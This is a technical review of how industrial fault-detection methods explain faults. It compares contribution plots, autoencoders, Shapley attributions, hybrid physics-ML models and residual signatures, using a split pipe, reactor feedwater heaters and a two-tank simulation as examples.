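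Westerhuis and colleagues tried this on a simulated reactor that makes synthetic rubber. In one batch, impurities entered with the feed halfway through. The tall bars were for the reactor temperature, the cooling water, the cooling jacket and the rate of heat release. The trends then showed that the reactor had briefly cooled, that the cooling system had warmed to compensate, and that the reaction was releasing less heat although the feed temperature was normal. The researchers correctly concluded that impurities had slowed the reaction. However, they already knew the answer, and there was no bar for impurities, so they needed knowledge of the chemistry to get from the bars to the cause.

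Alcala and Qin instead calculate a reconstruction-based contribution for each reading, which measures how much SPE falls after replacing that reading with the value that fits the model best. For reading i it equals eᵢ²/cᵢ, where eᵢ is the difference between the reading and its estimate, and cᵢ is the fraction of the squared error in that reading that reaches SPE. In the split pipe, c is 0.75 for every reading.

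For the bad meter, lowering flow A by 5 kg/s removes the entire error, so the method identifies both the faulty sensor and the size of its bias. For the blockage, the best single correction, raising flow A from 54 to about 66, removes only 66 percent of the error. The remaining SPE of 1.62 is about fourteen times the limit. No single bad sensor can account for that alarm, so the fault is probably in the pipework.

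Alcala and Qin proved that when one sensor has a large error, its reconstruction-based contribution is at least as large as any other sensor's. Ties are possible. In the example with three readings, correcting any one of them removes the whole error, so all three get the same score. This is a better answer than the ordinary plot's, which picks the wrong sensor, because one equation isn't enough to identify the faulty reading. A mass balance on three meters has the same limit.

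With moderate errors, noise affects the ranking. Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 single-sensor faults of random size in a process with six variables. SPE detected 78.4 percent of them and T² only 25.7 percent. Among the faults SPE detected, ordinary SPE contributions ranked the right sensor first in 78.3 percent of cases, and reconstruction-based contributions did so in 90.9 percent. In a 15-variable simulation, *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) found the biased sensor by reconstruction, but smearing still gave four other variables high bars.

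The method can also use past faults, because the correction can follow any pattern of readings, not just one sensor. Suppose the plant has a record of an earlier, milder blockage that cut the flow in A to 57, with 43 in B and a pressure drop of 41.6. Correcting the new readings along that pattern removes more than 99.9 percent of the new blockage's error. The same correction removes 66 percent of the bad meter's error, and only with the sign reversed, as if a blockage had cleared. One labelled example is enough to separate the two faults here, provided somebody identified and recorded it at the time.

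### Normal-behaviour models

A normal-behaviour model is trained on healthy operation and raises an alarm when readings depart from its prediction. PCA is the simplest such model. Many newer ones are autoencoders, neural networks that compress the readings into a few numbers and then rebuild them. An autoencoder can learn curved relations, such as the one between flow and pressure, so it could avoid the false alarm at 70 kg/s if its training data included loads that low.

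Training needs no examples of faults. *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of helicopter engines, trains an autoencoder on healthy data only and sets the alarm limit from the autoencoder's errors on those data. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) does much the same for simulated aircraft engines. It uses a regression to remove the effect of changing flight conditions, then compresses the readings into four numbers. The study reports that the detector caught most faults early with few false alarms. The study trained the detector on the first 85 percent of each engine's life and tested it on the last 10, so the model may have learned to treat some early wear as normal.

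Like PCA, an autoencoder can have its largest error on a reading that is correct. One remedy, called ARCANA, resembles reconstruction-based contributions. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), another survey, attributes it to Roelofs and colleagues, who developed it for wind turbines. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) applies it to the equipment that transfers heat from a city's network into buildings. The software searches for a correction to the readings that minimises

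(1 − α) · ½‖corrected − rebuilt‖² + α · (sum of the absolute corrections)

The first part makes the corrected readings look normal to the autoencoder. The second penalises corrections, which favours changing only a few readings, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The software averages each reading's correction over the anomaly and reports the three readings with the largest averages as candidate root causes.

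ARCANA assumes that a fault disturbs only a few readings. This works for a bad meter, where correcting one reading is enough. With the blockage in the split pipe, at least three of the four readings must change before they fit the normal pattern again, and ARCANA would then list readings that are all accurate.

### Fault classifiers and Shapley values

If a plant has labelled records of past faults, engineers can train a classifier to name the fault. A classifier trained on past blockages and meter errors would tell the two apart, which the contribution plot could not do. But Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024) note in *FaultExplainer* that data-driven methods often label faults that were not in their training data "unknown" without explaining them.

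The name of a fault does not show why the classifier chose it. Feature attribution tries to fill that gap, usually with Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the readings, and the winnings are the model's output, such as the probability of a given fault or an anomaly score. The software adds the readings one at a time and records how much each changes the output when it joins. Because the change depends on which readings are already present, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

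φᵢ = (1/d!) × the sum, over all d! orders, of [v(readings before i, and i) − v(readings before i)]

Here d is the number of readings and v(S) is the model's output when only the readings in S are known. The values add up to the difference between the output with all readings known and the output with none.

Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, used Shapley values to divide the squared prediction error (SPE) among the input features. In a dataset of car specifications, he replaced one value at a time with the largest in the test set. When he altered a car's weight, engine size had the largest raw error, but weight had the largest Shapley value. Over 957 such trials, the Shapley values identified the altered feature more often than the raw errors did.

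In the split pipe, suppose the software replaces any missing reading with its normal average. For the bad meter, flow A then receives 100 percent of SPE. For the blockage, the pressure drop receives 37 percent, flow A 32 percent, flow B 31 percent and the total flow nothing. The smearing is gone, and the two faults look quite different. But for the blockage, the pressure drop now ranks first because it has moved furthest from normal relative to its usual range. The Shapley values divide up the anomaly score correctly, but the top-ranked reading is not the flow in A, where the blockage is.

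The result also depends on what replaces the missing readings. Some versions draw each one independently at random from its own history. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this produces combinations that could never occur. In the split pipe, it might pair a total flow of 110 with branch flows of 54 and 36. Such random states have an average SPE of 3, nearly six times that of the bad meter. All four Shapley values are then negative, as if the faulty readings had made the pipe look healthier. Yet the analysts in that study rated this version the clearest.

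Other versions, such as Takeishi's, account for correlations between readings, so they can give a non-zero value to a reading the model doesn't use. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of a model that uses only X₁, when X₂ is correlated with it. Ignoring the correlation correctly gives X₂ a value of zero, but accounting for it can give X₂ a non-zero value, because knowing X₂ helps to predict X₁. An operator therefore needs to know which version is on the screen before treating a large value as a reason to inspect a sensor.

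Neither version traces a fault to its origin. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which X₁ drives X₂, X₂ drives X₃ and X₃ drives the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ adds no information, but the Shapley values, averaged over all the orders, are 1/3 for X₁, 5/6 for X₂ and 11/6 for X₃. X₁ gets the smallest value, although a fault would have started there. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) supplements attribution with causal analysis. It uses Shapley values (SHAP is the standard software for them) to select variables from the Tennessee Eastman process, then runs algorithms that try to infer from the data which variables drive which.

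### Attribution methods on process data

A recent test shows how much the choice of method matters. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a small but realistic water-treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. The records cover seven days of normal running and four days with 41 deliberate attacks. The test measures what fraction of the sensors responsible for each anomaly appears in a method's top three.

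KernelSHAP, a general-purpose way of estimating Shapley values, scored 0.055, slightly below the 0.059 expected from picking three of the 51 at random. ShaTS, a Shapley method designed for time series, scored 0.393, and Mishra and colleagues' own method scored 0.537. Their method evaluates a sensor by finding the three normal periods in which the other sensors behaved most like they do now, substituting that sensor's readings from those periods, and measuring how far the anomaly score falls. This replaces a suspect reading with one the plant could have produced under the same conditions.

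The result supports advocates' claim that better attribution is possible without equations, but attribution still lags far behind detection. The detector behind these scores found 90 percent of the anomalous data, and 95 percent of its alarms were right, yet the best list of three sensors omitted nearly half of those responsible. A list of ten raised the score to 0.694 but gave operators more equipment to check. Mishra and colleagues also applied the method to a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors and report that it consistently identified the sensors into which they had injected artificial faults.

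Two attribution methods can also disagree about the same decision. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) uses SHAP and integrated gradients to explain a neural-network classifier on the Tennessee Eastman process. Integrated gradients moves the inputs in small steps from a baseline to their actual values and adds up each input's effect on the output along the way. The two methods identified the same variables for most faults. For a disturbance in the reactor's cooling-water temperature, both identified the reactor temperature, the temperature of the water leaving the reactor and the cooling-water valve, which an engineer would find sensible.

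SHAP and integrated gradients gave different explanations for fault 8, a random variation in the composition of a feed stream, which the classifier recognised with 99 percent accuracy. SHAP gave the highest scores to the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water, while integrated gradients gave them to the reactor's cooling-water temperature and valve. Gravanis and colleagues prefer the SHAP list because its variables had moved further from normal, and deviations should be larger near the source. But neither method gave a high score to the instruments that analyse the composition of the reactor's feed. The classifier's label, "feed composition", is a better explanation than either list of variables.

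### Explanations by segment: a wire-crimping study

An explanation can also follow the stages of a process that operators already recognise. Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025) took this approach to crimping, in which a press squeezes a metal terminal around the strands of a wire, in *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*. Conventional monitors record the force during each stroke and compare a few areas under the force curve with limits an expert set. Operators can see which part of the curve broke a limit, but the limits need frequent recalibration and can miss subtle defects.

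Hofmann and colleagues recorded 1,617 force curves and deliberately made half of the crimps faulty by cutting off one to three strands or trapping insulation in the joint. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 80 percent of the curves. It classified 95.9 percent of the remaining 324 curves correctly. It rejected 6 of 161 good crimps and passed 4 of 163 defective ones, all four of which the existing monitor had also missed.

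A standard Shapley chart was of little use, because each force curve has 500 points. The nine most important contributed 0.01 to 0.02 each, and the other 491 together contributed 0.66. Hofmann and colleagues therefore averaged the values within each of the four phases of a crimp. The press aligns the terminal (centring), bends its flanks around the wire (rolling in), squeezes the metal and strands together (compression) and releases them (springback). The display colours each phase of the force curve by importance and shows the predicted fault above the curve.

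To check that the colours reflected what the classifier relied on, they retrained it 42 times with one or more phases blanked out or removed. Without the compression phase, accuracy fell to 86.1 percent. Without any other single phase, it stayed at about 95 percent. Springback had low Shapley values, but removing it together with compression cut accuracy to about 80 percent. The two phases share information about the peak force, so the model can do without one of them but not both. A phase with a low Shapley value may therefore still carry evidence.

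Two process experts also rated each phase, without seeing the model's output. For missing strands, both gave compression the top score of 3 and rolling in a 0 or 1. The average Shapley value was highest for rolling in, at 0.00196 per point against 0.00168 for compression. But compression covers 195 points and rolling in only 75, so compression's total contribution is more than twice as large. Adding up the values instead of averaging them would have matched the experts' ranking and pointed operators to a different part of the curve.

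## The case for combining them: learned models inside a physical structure

Engineers usually know how a plant is connected long before they can describe its behaviour in numbers. A piping diagram shows that two branches share one pressure drop, and mass has to balance at every junction, but the diagram doesn't show how strongly a ten-year-old valve resists the flow. Advocates of combining physical and learned models therefore argue that engineers don't have to choose between them, and should use physics for the structure and plant data to fill in what physics leaves unknown. *Hybrid modeling* (2020) calls the result a grey-box model. On this account, it generalises better than a purely learned model because the partial physics narrows the range of behaviour that training has to search.

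Researchers have combined physical and learned models in at least five ways, which differ in how much of the physics remains when the software reports a fault. Applying each to the split pipe with the partial blockage in branch A shows the difference.

### Equations with fitted coefficients

In the simplest combination, which PRO-AID already uses, engineers write the equations and fit their coefficients to plant data. For the split pipe, the coefficients were 0.01 for branch A and 0.0225 for branch B.

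If the software keeps refitting the coefficients, they can serve as a diagnosis. With A partly blocked, the pressure drop is 47.61 at a flow of 54, so A's coefficient is 47.61/54² = 0.0163, which is 63 percent above the healthy value, while B's stays at 0.0225. The operator learns that branch A resists the flow more than it used to. If meter A reads 65 instead of the true 60 while the drop stays at its normal 36, the coefficient is 36/65² = 0.0085. That would mean a 15 percent fall in resistance, but pipes seldom clear themselves, so the meter is probably wrong.

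*Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (Imhogiemhe, Jus and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a closed water loop with a pump, a control valve, a heat exchanger and a tank. Six parameters describe the components. The researchers simulated 305,760 operating points, changing one parameter at a time, and trained a decision tree to identify the changed parameter from four pressures and the flow. A second model estimates the parameter's new value. The software then puts that value into the simulator and accepts the diagnosis only if the simulated pressures match the measured ones to within 0.01 bar.

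On simulated faults, the tree picked the right parameter 95 percent of the time. It could not separate the pump's rated head from its rated flow, since both affect every reading in the same way at most valve openings, so the researchers merged them into one class. The simulated faults did not include a bad sensor, so a biased pressure gauge would either lead to a healthy component being blamed or fail the final match.

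### Learned residuals on a structural model

Engineers sometimes can't write an equation but know which quantities it connects. A structural model records only those connections. Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate it with three tanks in a row, described by 12 equations with 10 unknown quantities and three sensors. Software searches for the smallest groups of equations that contain one more equation than unknowns, because each group can test one part of the plant separately. Within each group, the software uses all but one of the equations to calculate the unknowns, and the remaining equation gives the residual. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the unknown functions with neural networks trained on fault-free data.

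The fault signatures come from the structure, so in principle the change does not alter them. In the split pipe, a network learns from healthy records how the drop depends on the flow in A, and r2 becomes the measured drop minus the network's prediction. A blockage in A still moves r2 and r4 and leaves r1 and r3 at zero. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) had already shown in a case study that such residuals can locate unknown faults without training data from faults.

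But a network learns whatever fits its data, including correlations that hold only while the plant is healthy. Residual r4 should predict the drop from the total flow minus the flow in B. In normal running B always carries 40 percent of the total, so a network could predict the drop equally well from the flow in B alone, and r4 would become a copy of r3. A blockage in B would then change both residuals. Because r4's dependency list omits that blockage, the software would rule out the real fault.

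Mohammadi and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulation of two tanks, where one residual kept reacting to an obstruction that should not have affected it. One remedy is to also train on records of faults elsewhere in the plant, which count as healthy data for the parts those faults do not affect. In the split pipe, a single record of a blockage in B would give the network for r4 an example in which B alone does not determine the drop.

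They also train several networks for each residual. When the networks disagree, the plant is probably in conditions that the training data did not cover, and the software withholds the alarm. The networks also estimate the noise, so the alarm limit widens when readings are naturally more variable. The table compares this scheme with a fixed limit. In the table, a false alarm means a residual fires during a fault that should not trigger it, and a miss means it does not fire during a fault that should. The figures are average percentages of samples.

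| System | False alarms, fixed limit | False alarms, new scheme | Misses, fixed limit | Misses, new scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated tanks | 14.1 | 2.2 | 21.1 | 43.8 |
| Truck exhaust treatment | 13.8 | 4.0 | 51.1 | 72.9 |
| Petrol engine on a test bench | 4.8 | 0.4 | 54.3 | 67.3 |

The truck data came from real hardware that engineers had fitted with clogged parts. Fewer false alarms make the isolation logic safer, but the residuals then missed nearly three-quarters of the samples they should have caught. This was partly because a real fault also takes the plant outside the training data. A fault that lasts for hours offers many more samples, but a brief one might go unnoticed.

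### Simulated quantities as network inputs

Engineers can also run a physical model alongside the plant and give its results to a neural network. In *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* (2019), a calibrated model supplies virtual sensor readings and its own fitted parameters, and an autoencoder learns what is normal for all of them together. For the blocked pipe, the network would receive the coefficient of 0.0163 along with the four readings. A contribution plot could then include a bar for the resistance of branch A, which is much closer to a cause than a bar for the flow in A.

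The network still determines how much that bar matters. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) observe in their systematic review, *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, that a network fed by a physical model remains a black box and can still give implausible answers.

Putting the learned model before the physical model keeps more of the explanation. In a gearbox study that the review describes, a random forest estimates the pitted area of a gear from its vibration, and a physical model of pit growth then calculates how many cycles remain. The learned model supplies only the pitted area, which an inspector could measure.

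### Physical rules in the training loss

A network can learn from physics without containing any equations. During training, the software minimises a loss, a number that measures the network's errors, and engineers can add a penalty for breaking physical rules:

loss = prediction error + β × rule violations

*Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (Niggemann, Ehrhardt and Diedrich, 2026) uses rules such as "flows balance" or "a higher pump performance should not reduce the flow downstream". Each relation gets a truth value of 1/(1 + violation/tolerance). With a tolerance of 1 kg/s, a mass balance that is out by 4 kg/s gets a truth value of 0.2, and training penalises any shortfall below a required truth value.

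The network trains only on normal data. It estimates unmeasured quantities as virtual sensors and forecasts how every quantity should behave. Engineers list beforehand which quantities each fault disturbs directly, and the software looks for the fault whose quantities departed from the forecast first. An operator can follow that reasoning, but it comes from the list and the timing. The rules used in training are not applied afterward.

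The rules did not clearly help either. Niggemann and colleagues trained the same network with and without rules on the Tennessee Eastman process. Over 380 fault cases, the group of earliest symptoms included the true fault 64.4 percent of the time with rules and 64.7 percent without. The groups held about two candidates on average, and random choice would have scored about 8 percent. In some artificial systems, rules improved the virtual sensors but suppressed weak symptoms. The method identified the faulty pump in 29 of 30 recordings from another simulated plant, but every version tested there used rules, so the rules' contribution there is unknown.

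### Cause-and-effect graphs estimated from data

The most ambitious combination estimates the causal map itself from plant records and uses the plant diagram to remove links that make no physical sense. The usual test, Granger causality, checks whether one variable's history improves the prediction of another's future (*A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*, 2025). Transfer entropy measures how much that history reduces uncertainty about the other variable, and the two are equivalent for linear processes with normally distributed noise (*Operator theoretic causality analysis of fluid flows using linearized dynamics*, 2025). *Copula Entropy* (2025) describes a method that uses transfer entropy to estimate the delays between a plant's sensors, builds a graph from them and traces a fault back to its root cause.

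Kolonin and Dvortsevoy (2026), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Industrial Automation*, tried this on a district-heating network with three substations, using 2,106 hourly values of 55 signals. They subtracted a seven-hour moving average and looked for the delay, from 1 to 24 hours, at which each pair of signals correlated most strongly. This is weaker than a full Granger test, which also accounts for the second signal's own history. They then pruned the resulting graph of links. If the same kind of sensor at two substations changed in the same hour, they attributed this to a shared influence such as the weather and removed the link. They kept the link only if the delay matched the time water takes to travel between the two substations. Only one link between substations remained under every way of processing the data.

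Feedback control is the main difficulty. When hot water begins to cool, a controller opens a valve, so the records show temperature changes followed by valve movements, and the estimated causal arrow runs from temperature to valve. An operator tracing a sticking valve needs to know the valve's effect on the temperature, but that effect hardly shows in the records because the controller keeps the temperature steady. Kolonin and Dvortsevoy warn that the estimated direction may be the opposite of the real effect. In *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels* (2026), two estimation methods distinguished the level loop from the acidity loop in a simulated neutralisation plant. This helps to identify which loop a disturbance is in, but not the direction of the arrows inside that loop.

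The split pipe shows a different problem. In healthy records, the flows in branches A and B rise and fall together with the load, so an estimated graph would link them with a plus sign. But a blockage in A makes the flow in B rise as the flow in A falls. The piping diagram would not remove the link, because the two branches are connected.

Another option is to use plant documentation for the whole graph of how faults can spread, and learning only to find symptoms. In *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information*, Steude, Diedrich and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on normal data to flag abnormal subsystems. An algorithm then searches the graph, favouring subsystems that are abnormal themselves and could have caused the symptoms. In simulations, its list of possible causes included the true subsystem in 82 percent of cases and narrowed the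 search in 73 percent.

### What an operator could check

If each combination reported the blockage in branch A, the operator would have different evidence to go on.

| Combination | Where the link from blockage to readings comes from | What the operator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted coefficients | The engineers' equation for the pipe | The coefficient, by hand, from the drop and the flow |
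| Learned residuals on a structural model | The list of quantities in each residual | The list, against the piping diagram. The learned curve needs a plot of drop against flow |
| Simulated inputs | The physical model as far as the coefficient, then the network | The coefficient, but not its weight in the alarm |
| Rules in the training loss | The engineers' list of quantities that each fault disturbs | The list and the order of the symptoms, but not whether the network obeys the rules |
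| Estimated graph | Past records, less the links that engineers removed | Whether a pipe or controller joins two variables, but not an arrow's direction or sign |

### Faults that develop slowly

The learned part of any of these systems can hide a slow fault by adapting to it. Suppose the blockage in A builds up over a year and the software refits the pipe's coefficient every week. The coefficient rises by about 1 percent a week, from 0.01 to 0.0163, and the residual stays within the noise. The operator gets no warning unless the software also compares the coefficient with its original value.

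Forecasting from recent data has the same weakness. Niggemann and colleagues represent normal operation with a forecast that starts from the plant's state a short time earlier, and they acknowledge that the fault may already have affected that state. If a fault grows slowly enough, the forecast drifts along with the readings.

*Physics-informed State-space Neural Networks for Transport Phenomena* (2023) uses two models instead. A nominal model represents the fault-free system, while a twin's parameters change once the software detects degradation. The difference between them shows how far the plant has drifted. The nominal model is only as accurate as its initial fit, so after a legitimate change, such as the new gauge at Toledo, someone has to refit it or the software will report a fault that isn't there.

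### Gains over purely data-driven models

Braun and colleagues searched for work published between 2012 and May 2025 and narrowed nearly 5,000 records to 118 original studies. For every way of adding physics, studies reported better predictions than those of conventional models, whether the task was to detect a fault, diagnose it, assess wear or predict remaining life.

Most studies measured those gains in ways that make them hard to attribute to physics. Only a minority removed the physics and retrained an otherwise identical model. Most compared a complex new model with a simple one, such as a standalone random forest, so the extra complexity could explain the improvement. In one study, the researchers fitted the constants of their physical laws to all their data, including the test set. No study connected its gain in accuracy to better maintenance decisions.

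About half of the studies concern lithium-ion batteries or bearings, whose physics is unusually well understood, and none reported use in a working plant. The Tennessee Eastman experiment by Niggemann and colleagues is closer to a process plant. It compared the same network with and without rules and found no gain from adding them. But this is a single test, and some of the rules were nearly inactive during training.

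There is even less evidence that these methods improve explanations. Braun and colleagues call interpretability "among the most frequently claimed yet least substantiated benefits" of these methods. Several studies claimed it only because their model included physical knowledge. Others presented plots in which the network's internal values formed separate clusters for different faults. Such a plot shows that the network can distinguish a blocked pipe from a bad meter, but it doesn't show an operator why the network diagnosed one rather than the other.

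## Does the explanation name the true cause?

Advocates of physical models argue that only physics-based diagnosis explains a fault. Its equations link each fault to its symptoms by determining how a known cause, such as a blockage or a biased meter, changes the readings. A feature attribution, by contrast, describes how a detector reached its output, not what happened in the plant. Nguyen and colleagues take this view, crediting the explainability of their diagnoses to tracing cause and effect between faults and symptoms. They write that data-driven solutions are often considered "shallow, brittle, and opaque".

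Both premises hold up fairly well, but the conclusion doesn't fully follow from them. Several faults can fit the same readings even when the equations link each fault to its symptoms correctly. An attribution that explains only the detector can still lead an operator to the right sensor. Only experiments can show how often either happens, and the experiments so far are small.

### Nineteen faults, six residuals

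Nguyen and colleagues tested the method behind PRO-AID on records from the high-pressure feedwater system of a working pressurized-water reactor. The system heats water on its way to the steam generators and has four heaters, three feed pumps and three drain pumps.

A shortage of sensors limited which equipment the study could diagnose. The feed pumps and two of the heaters have too few instruments to support a diagnostic model. Each drain pump has a single residual, which a failing pump or any of three faulty sensors would disturb, so it can show that a fault exists but not which one. That left the last two heaters, 1A and 1B, which work side by side. In each one, steam condenses around tubes that carry the feedwater, and the condensate drains away. No meter measures the feedwater flow through either heater, so virtual sensors estimate it.

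Six residuals cover the pair:

- r2 checks how the feedwater divides between the heaters against the usual ratio.
- r6 and r8 check heat transfer in 1A against a model fitted to plant data. The first takes the feedwater flow from balance equations, the second from the usual ratio.
- r7 and r9 do the same for 1B.
- r10 checks that water enters both heaters at the same temperature, since both streams come from one pipe.

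Nguyen and colleagues list 19 possible faults. Each heater can suffer fouling (deposits on its heat-transfer surfaces), a tube leak, a shell leak or a tube blockage, and any of 11 sensors can fail. The table groups the faults by the residuals each would disturb.

| Non-zero residuals | Faults with this signature |
|---|---|
| r6, r8 | Fouling in 1A; steam-pressure sensor of 1A |
| r7, r9 | Fouling in 1B |
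| r2, r7, r9 | Tube blockage in 1A; tube blockage in 1B |
| r2, r6, r7, r8, r9 | Tube leak in 1A; tube leak in 1B |
| r6, r7, r8 | Shell leak in 1A |
| r6, r8, r9 | Shell leak in 1B |
| r6, r7, r8, r9 | Total-flow meter |
| r2, r6, r7, r8, r10 | Inlet thermometer of 1A |
| r2, r6, r7, r8 | Outlet thermometer, drain thermometer or drain-flow meter of 1A |
| r2, r6, r7, r9, r10 | Inlet thermometer of 1B |
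| r2, r6, r7, r9 | Outlet thermometer, drain thermometer or drain-flow meter of 1B |
| r6, r7, r9 | Steam-pressure sensor of 1B |

Every fault disturbs at least two residuals, so the method should detect all 19. It can isolate only seven, because the other 12 fall into five groups whose members share the same signature. An operator could learn that a tube had leaked, for example, but not in which heater.

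Three of the published signatures may be misprints. The heaters share a design, so the signature of a fault in 1B should match that of the same fault in 1A, with r6 and r7 swapped and r8 and r9 swapped. The signatures for a shell leak, a tube blockage and a faulty steam-pressure sensor in 1B don't fit this pattern. Correcting them would make the two tube blockages distinguishable but make fouling in 1B look like a faulty pressure sensor. The totals would still be seven and 12.

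### An abnormal startup

Nguyen and colleagues fitted the heat-transfer models to records of a plant startup from 40 to 100 percent power. After the plant reached full power, both heaters transferred heat less well than the models predicted. Residuals r6, r7, r8 and r9 became non-zero, while r2 and r10 stayed at zero.

The only single fault with that signature is an error in the total-flow meter, which would corrupt the virtual flow readings for both heaters without changing the ratio between them. Fouling in both heaters at once would also produce it, since fouling disturbs r6 and r8 in 1A and r7 and r9 in 1B. Nguyen and colleagues reported both explanations. If two faults together disturb every residual that either disturbs alone, eight other pairs in their table fit the readings equally well, such as a shell leak in 1A with fouling in 1B.

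Nguyen and colleagues thought fouling more likely, because the meter's error would have had to develop within 17 days and then stop growing. They also checked three temperature differences that engineers commonly use to judge heaters. One of these, the gap between steam and outgoing feedwater temperatures, had widened in both heaters. Measuring this gap does not require the flow meter, so the change favours fouling, unless the true flow had risen without the meter showing it.

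The plant operator later confirmed that the two heaters were behaving abnormally, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as a double-blind finding. It is good evidence that the method can detect a real change and locate it in the right part of the plant, but it doesn't show that the method named the cause, which the study says was "not immediately clear". There may have been no fault in the ordinary sense. Before a shutdown the plant dissolves magnetite, an iron oxide, from the heat-transfer surfaces, and new deposits may have settled after the restart. In that case the models were trained on data from freshly cleaned heaters, and the residuals reflected the heaters' return to a normal state.

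Nguyen and colleagues also added errors of 3 °C to recorded temperatures, after resetting the residuals to remove the effect of the startup. An error in the inlet thermometer of 1A disturbed r2, r6, r7, r8 and r10, a pattern that matched only that fault. The same error in the outlet thermometer disturbed the same residuals except r10, which left three possible causes: the outlet thermometer, the drain thermometer and the drain-flow meter.

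### From a violated equation to a root cause

How far such a method can narrow down a fault depends on the instruments as much as on the physics. Argonne National Laboratory's *Sensor Assignment* describes an analysis of the same feedwater system in which the software could not distinguish a biased inlet thermometer on heater 1B from three other sensor faults. In the 2022 table, that fault has its own signature only because of r10, which compares two thermometers the plant already had. Without r10, the fault would share a signature with faults in exactly three other sensors.

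Where no such comparison exists, the plant needs another sensor. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML High-Pressure Feedwater System*, working out the minimum set of sensors is fairly straightforward for existing reactors, but the cost of running cable to the sensors is an obstacle. Added sensors would still miss some damage, since Argonne notes that the early stages of stress corrosion cracking and of fretting wear on heat-exchanger tubes are not directly observable.

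More sensors would not remove the assumptions in the reasoning. Kościelny and Bartyś (2025), in *Investigating the Problem of Misdiagnosis in Model-Based Fault Diagnosis*, simulated two tanks with exact models, perfect instruments and no noise, and still obtained diagnoses that were logically correct but physically false. The first tank drains through a pipe into the second, which drains through an outlet pipe. Either tank can leak, and either pipe can become blocked. Three residuals measure errors in the mass balance of the first tank, the second tank, and both together.

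In one run, Kościelny and Bartyś gradually blocked the connecting pipe and the outlet pipe. The first blockage reduced the flow into the second tank and the other reduced the flow out of it, so the effects cancelled and left that tank's balance with a zero residual. The other two balances were violated, which is the signature of a leak in the first tank. For about 18 hours of simulated time, the standard signature method diagnosed this nonexistent leak and listed neither blockage, because it excludes both blockages when the second tank's residual is zero.

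Such an error could be dangerous. Kościelny and Bartyś imagine that the tanks hold aviation fuel, the first tank leaks and the outlet of the second is blocked. The effects of these faults can cancel out in the combined balance, and the signature method then reports a blocked connecting pipe. The suggested precaution is to cut off the supply if the first tank gets too full. Meanwhile, fuel is escaping and could ignite, as it did at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005.

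Keeping the signs of the residuals removes much of the problem. Kościelny and Bartyś examined 19 combinations of tank condition and residual signs, with up to two faults at a time. The signature method omitted the true condition in four combinations, all with faults that cancelled. When it used signs, it omitted none. A second method also used signs but reported only the smallest sets of faults that explained the readings, and it failed in three cases. All three combined a leak in the second tank with a blocked outlet. In two, one fault outweighed the other and was enough to explain the readings. In the third, the faults cancelled completely and no residual moved. Preferring the simplest explanation can also mislead operators in real plants. At the reactor, it would have meant blaming the total-flow meter rather than fouling in both heaters.

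Control loops can keep a fault from showing up in any equation that omits what the controller adjusted. They can also make a biased meter look exactly like a leak, as in the split pipe.

Even a correct diagnosis may only restate the violated equation. Nguyen and colleagues use "fouling" for any fault or internal change that affects heat transfer. If a drain valve stuck and flooded part of a heater, the diagnosis would probably also be fouling, because water would cover some of the tubes where steam should condense. A maintenance engineer who opened the heater to clean it would find no deposits. The physics supports the conclusion that heat transfer has fallen, but attributing the fall to deposits depends on which causes the engineers considered. The split-pipe example had the same kind of error because a leak was missing from its signature table.

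### What an attribution describes

Developers of attribution methods mostly accept that attributions describe the detector. Gravanis and colleagues say they aim to explain a neural network's decisions. Mishra and colleagues want explanations to be faithful to the detector, and they warn that methods that rank readings by how far they have deviated often fall into a "symptom-as-cause" trap.

Mishra and colleagues tested different detectors on the same attacks on the water-treatment plant, with the same attribution method, and found that the accuracy of the explanation depended on the detector. With an autoencoder, the top three sensors included 42.5 percent of those responsible. With a transformer, a network designed for sequences, they included 56.4 percent. Better detection did not guarantee better explanation. The autoencoder detected attacks slightly better than a closely related network,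 the variational autoencoder, but the latter's top three sensors included 53.7 percent of those responsible.

The variable at the top of the list is often not the true cause. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested such lists on 156 manipulations of individual sensors and actuators, 67 from two water testbeds and 89 from a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process. They ranked the variables by the detector's error at the moment of the alarm. With the best of five detectors, the manipulated variable ranked first in 39 percent of the detected attacks and in the top ten in 68 percent. With the worst, it ranked first in 8 percent.

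Fung and colleagues traced the poor results to both the timing of the alarm and the kind of manipulation. In one attack on the water-treatment plant, someone falsified a chemical sensor's reading, and part of the plant shut down in response. The detector raised its alarm more than 100 seconds after the attack began, when many healthy readings had also drifted from their expected values. Fung and colleagues then repeated the attributions on data that began exactly when the manipulation did. For one detector, this moved the manipulated variable from about a quarter of the way down LEMNA's ranking to about a ninth, on average. The rankings by the detector's raw error hardly changed. Even with this exact timing, which an operator would not know in practice, on-off devices such as valves remained hard to identify.

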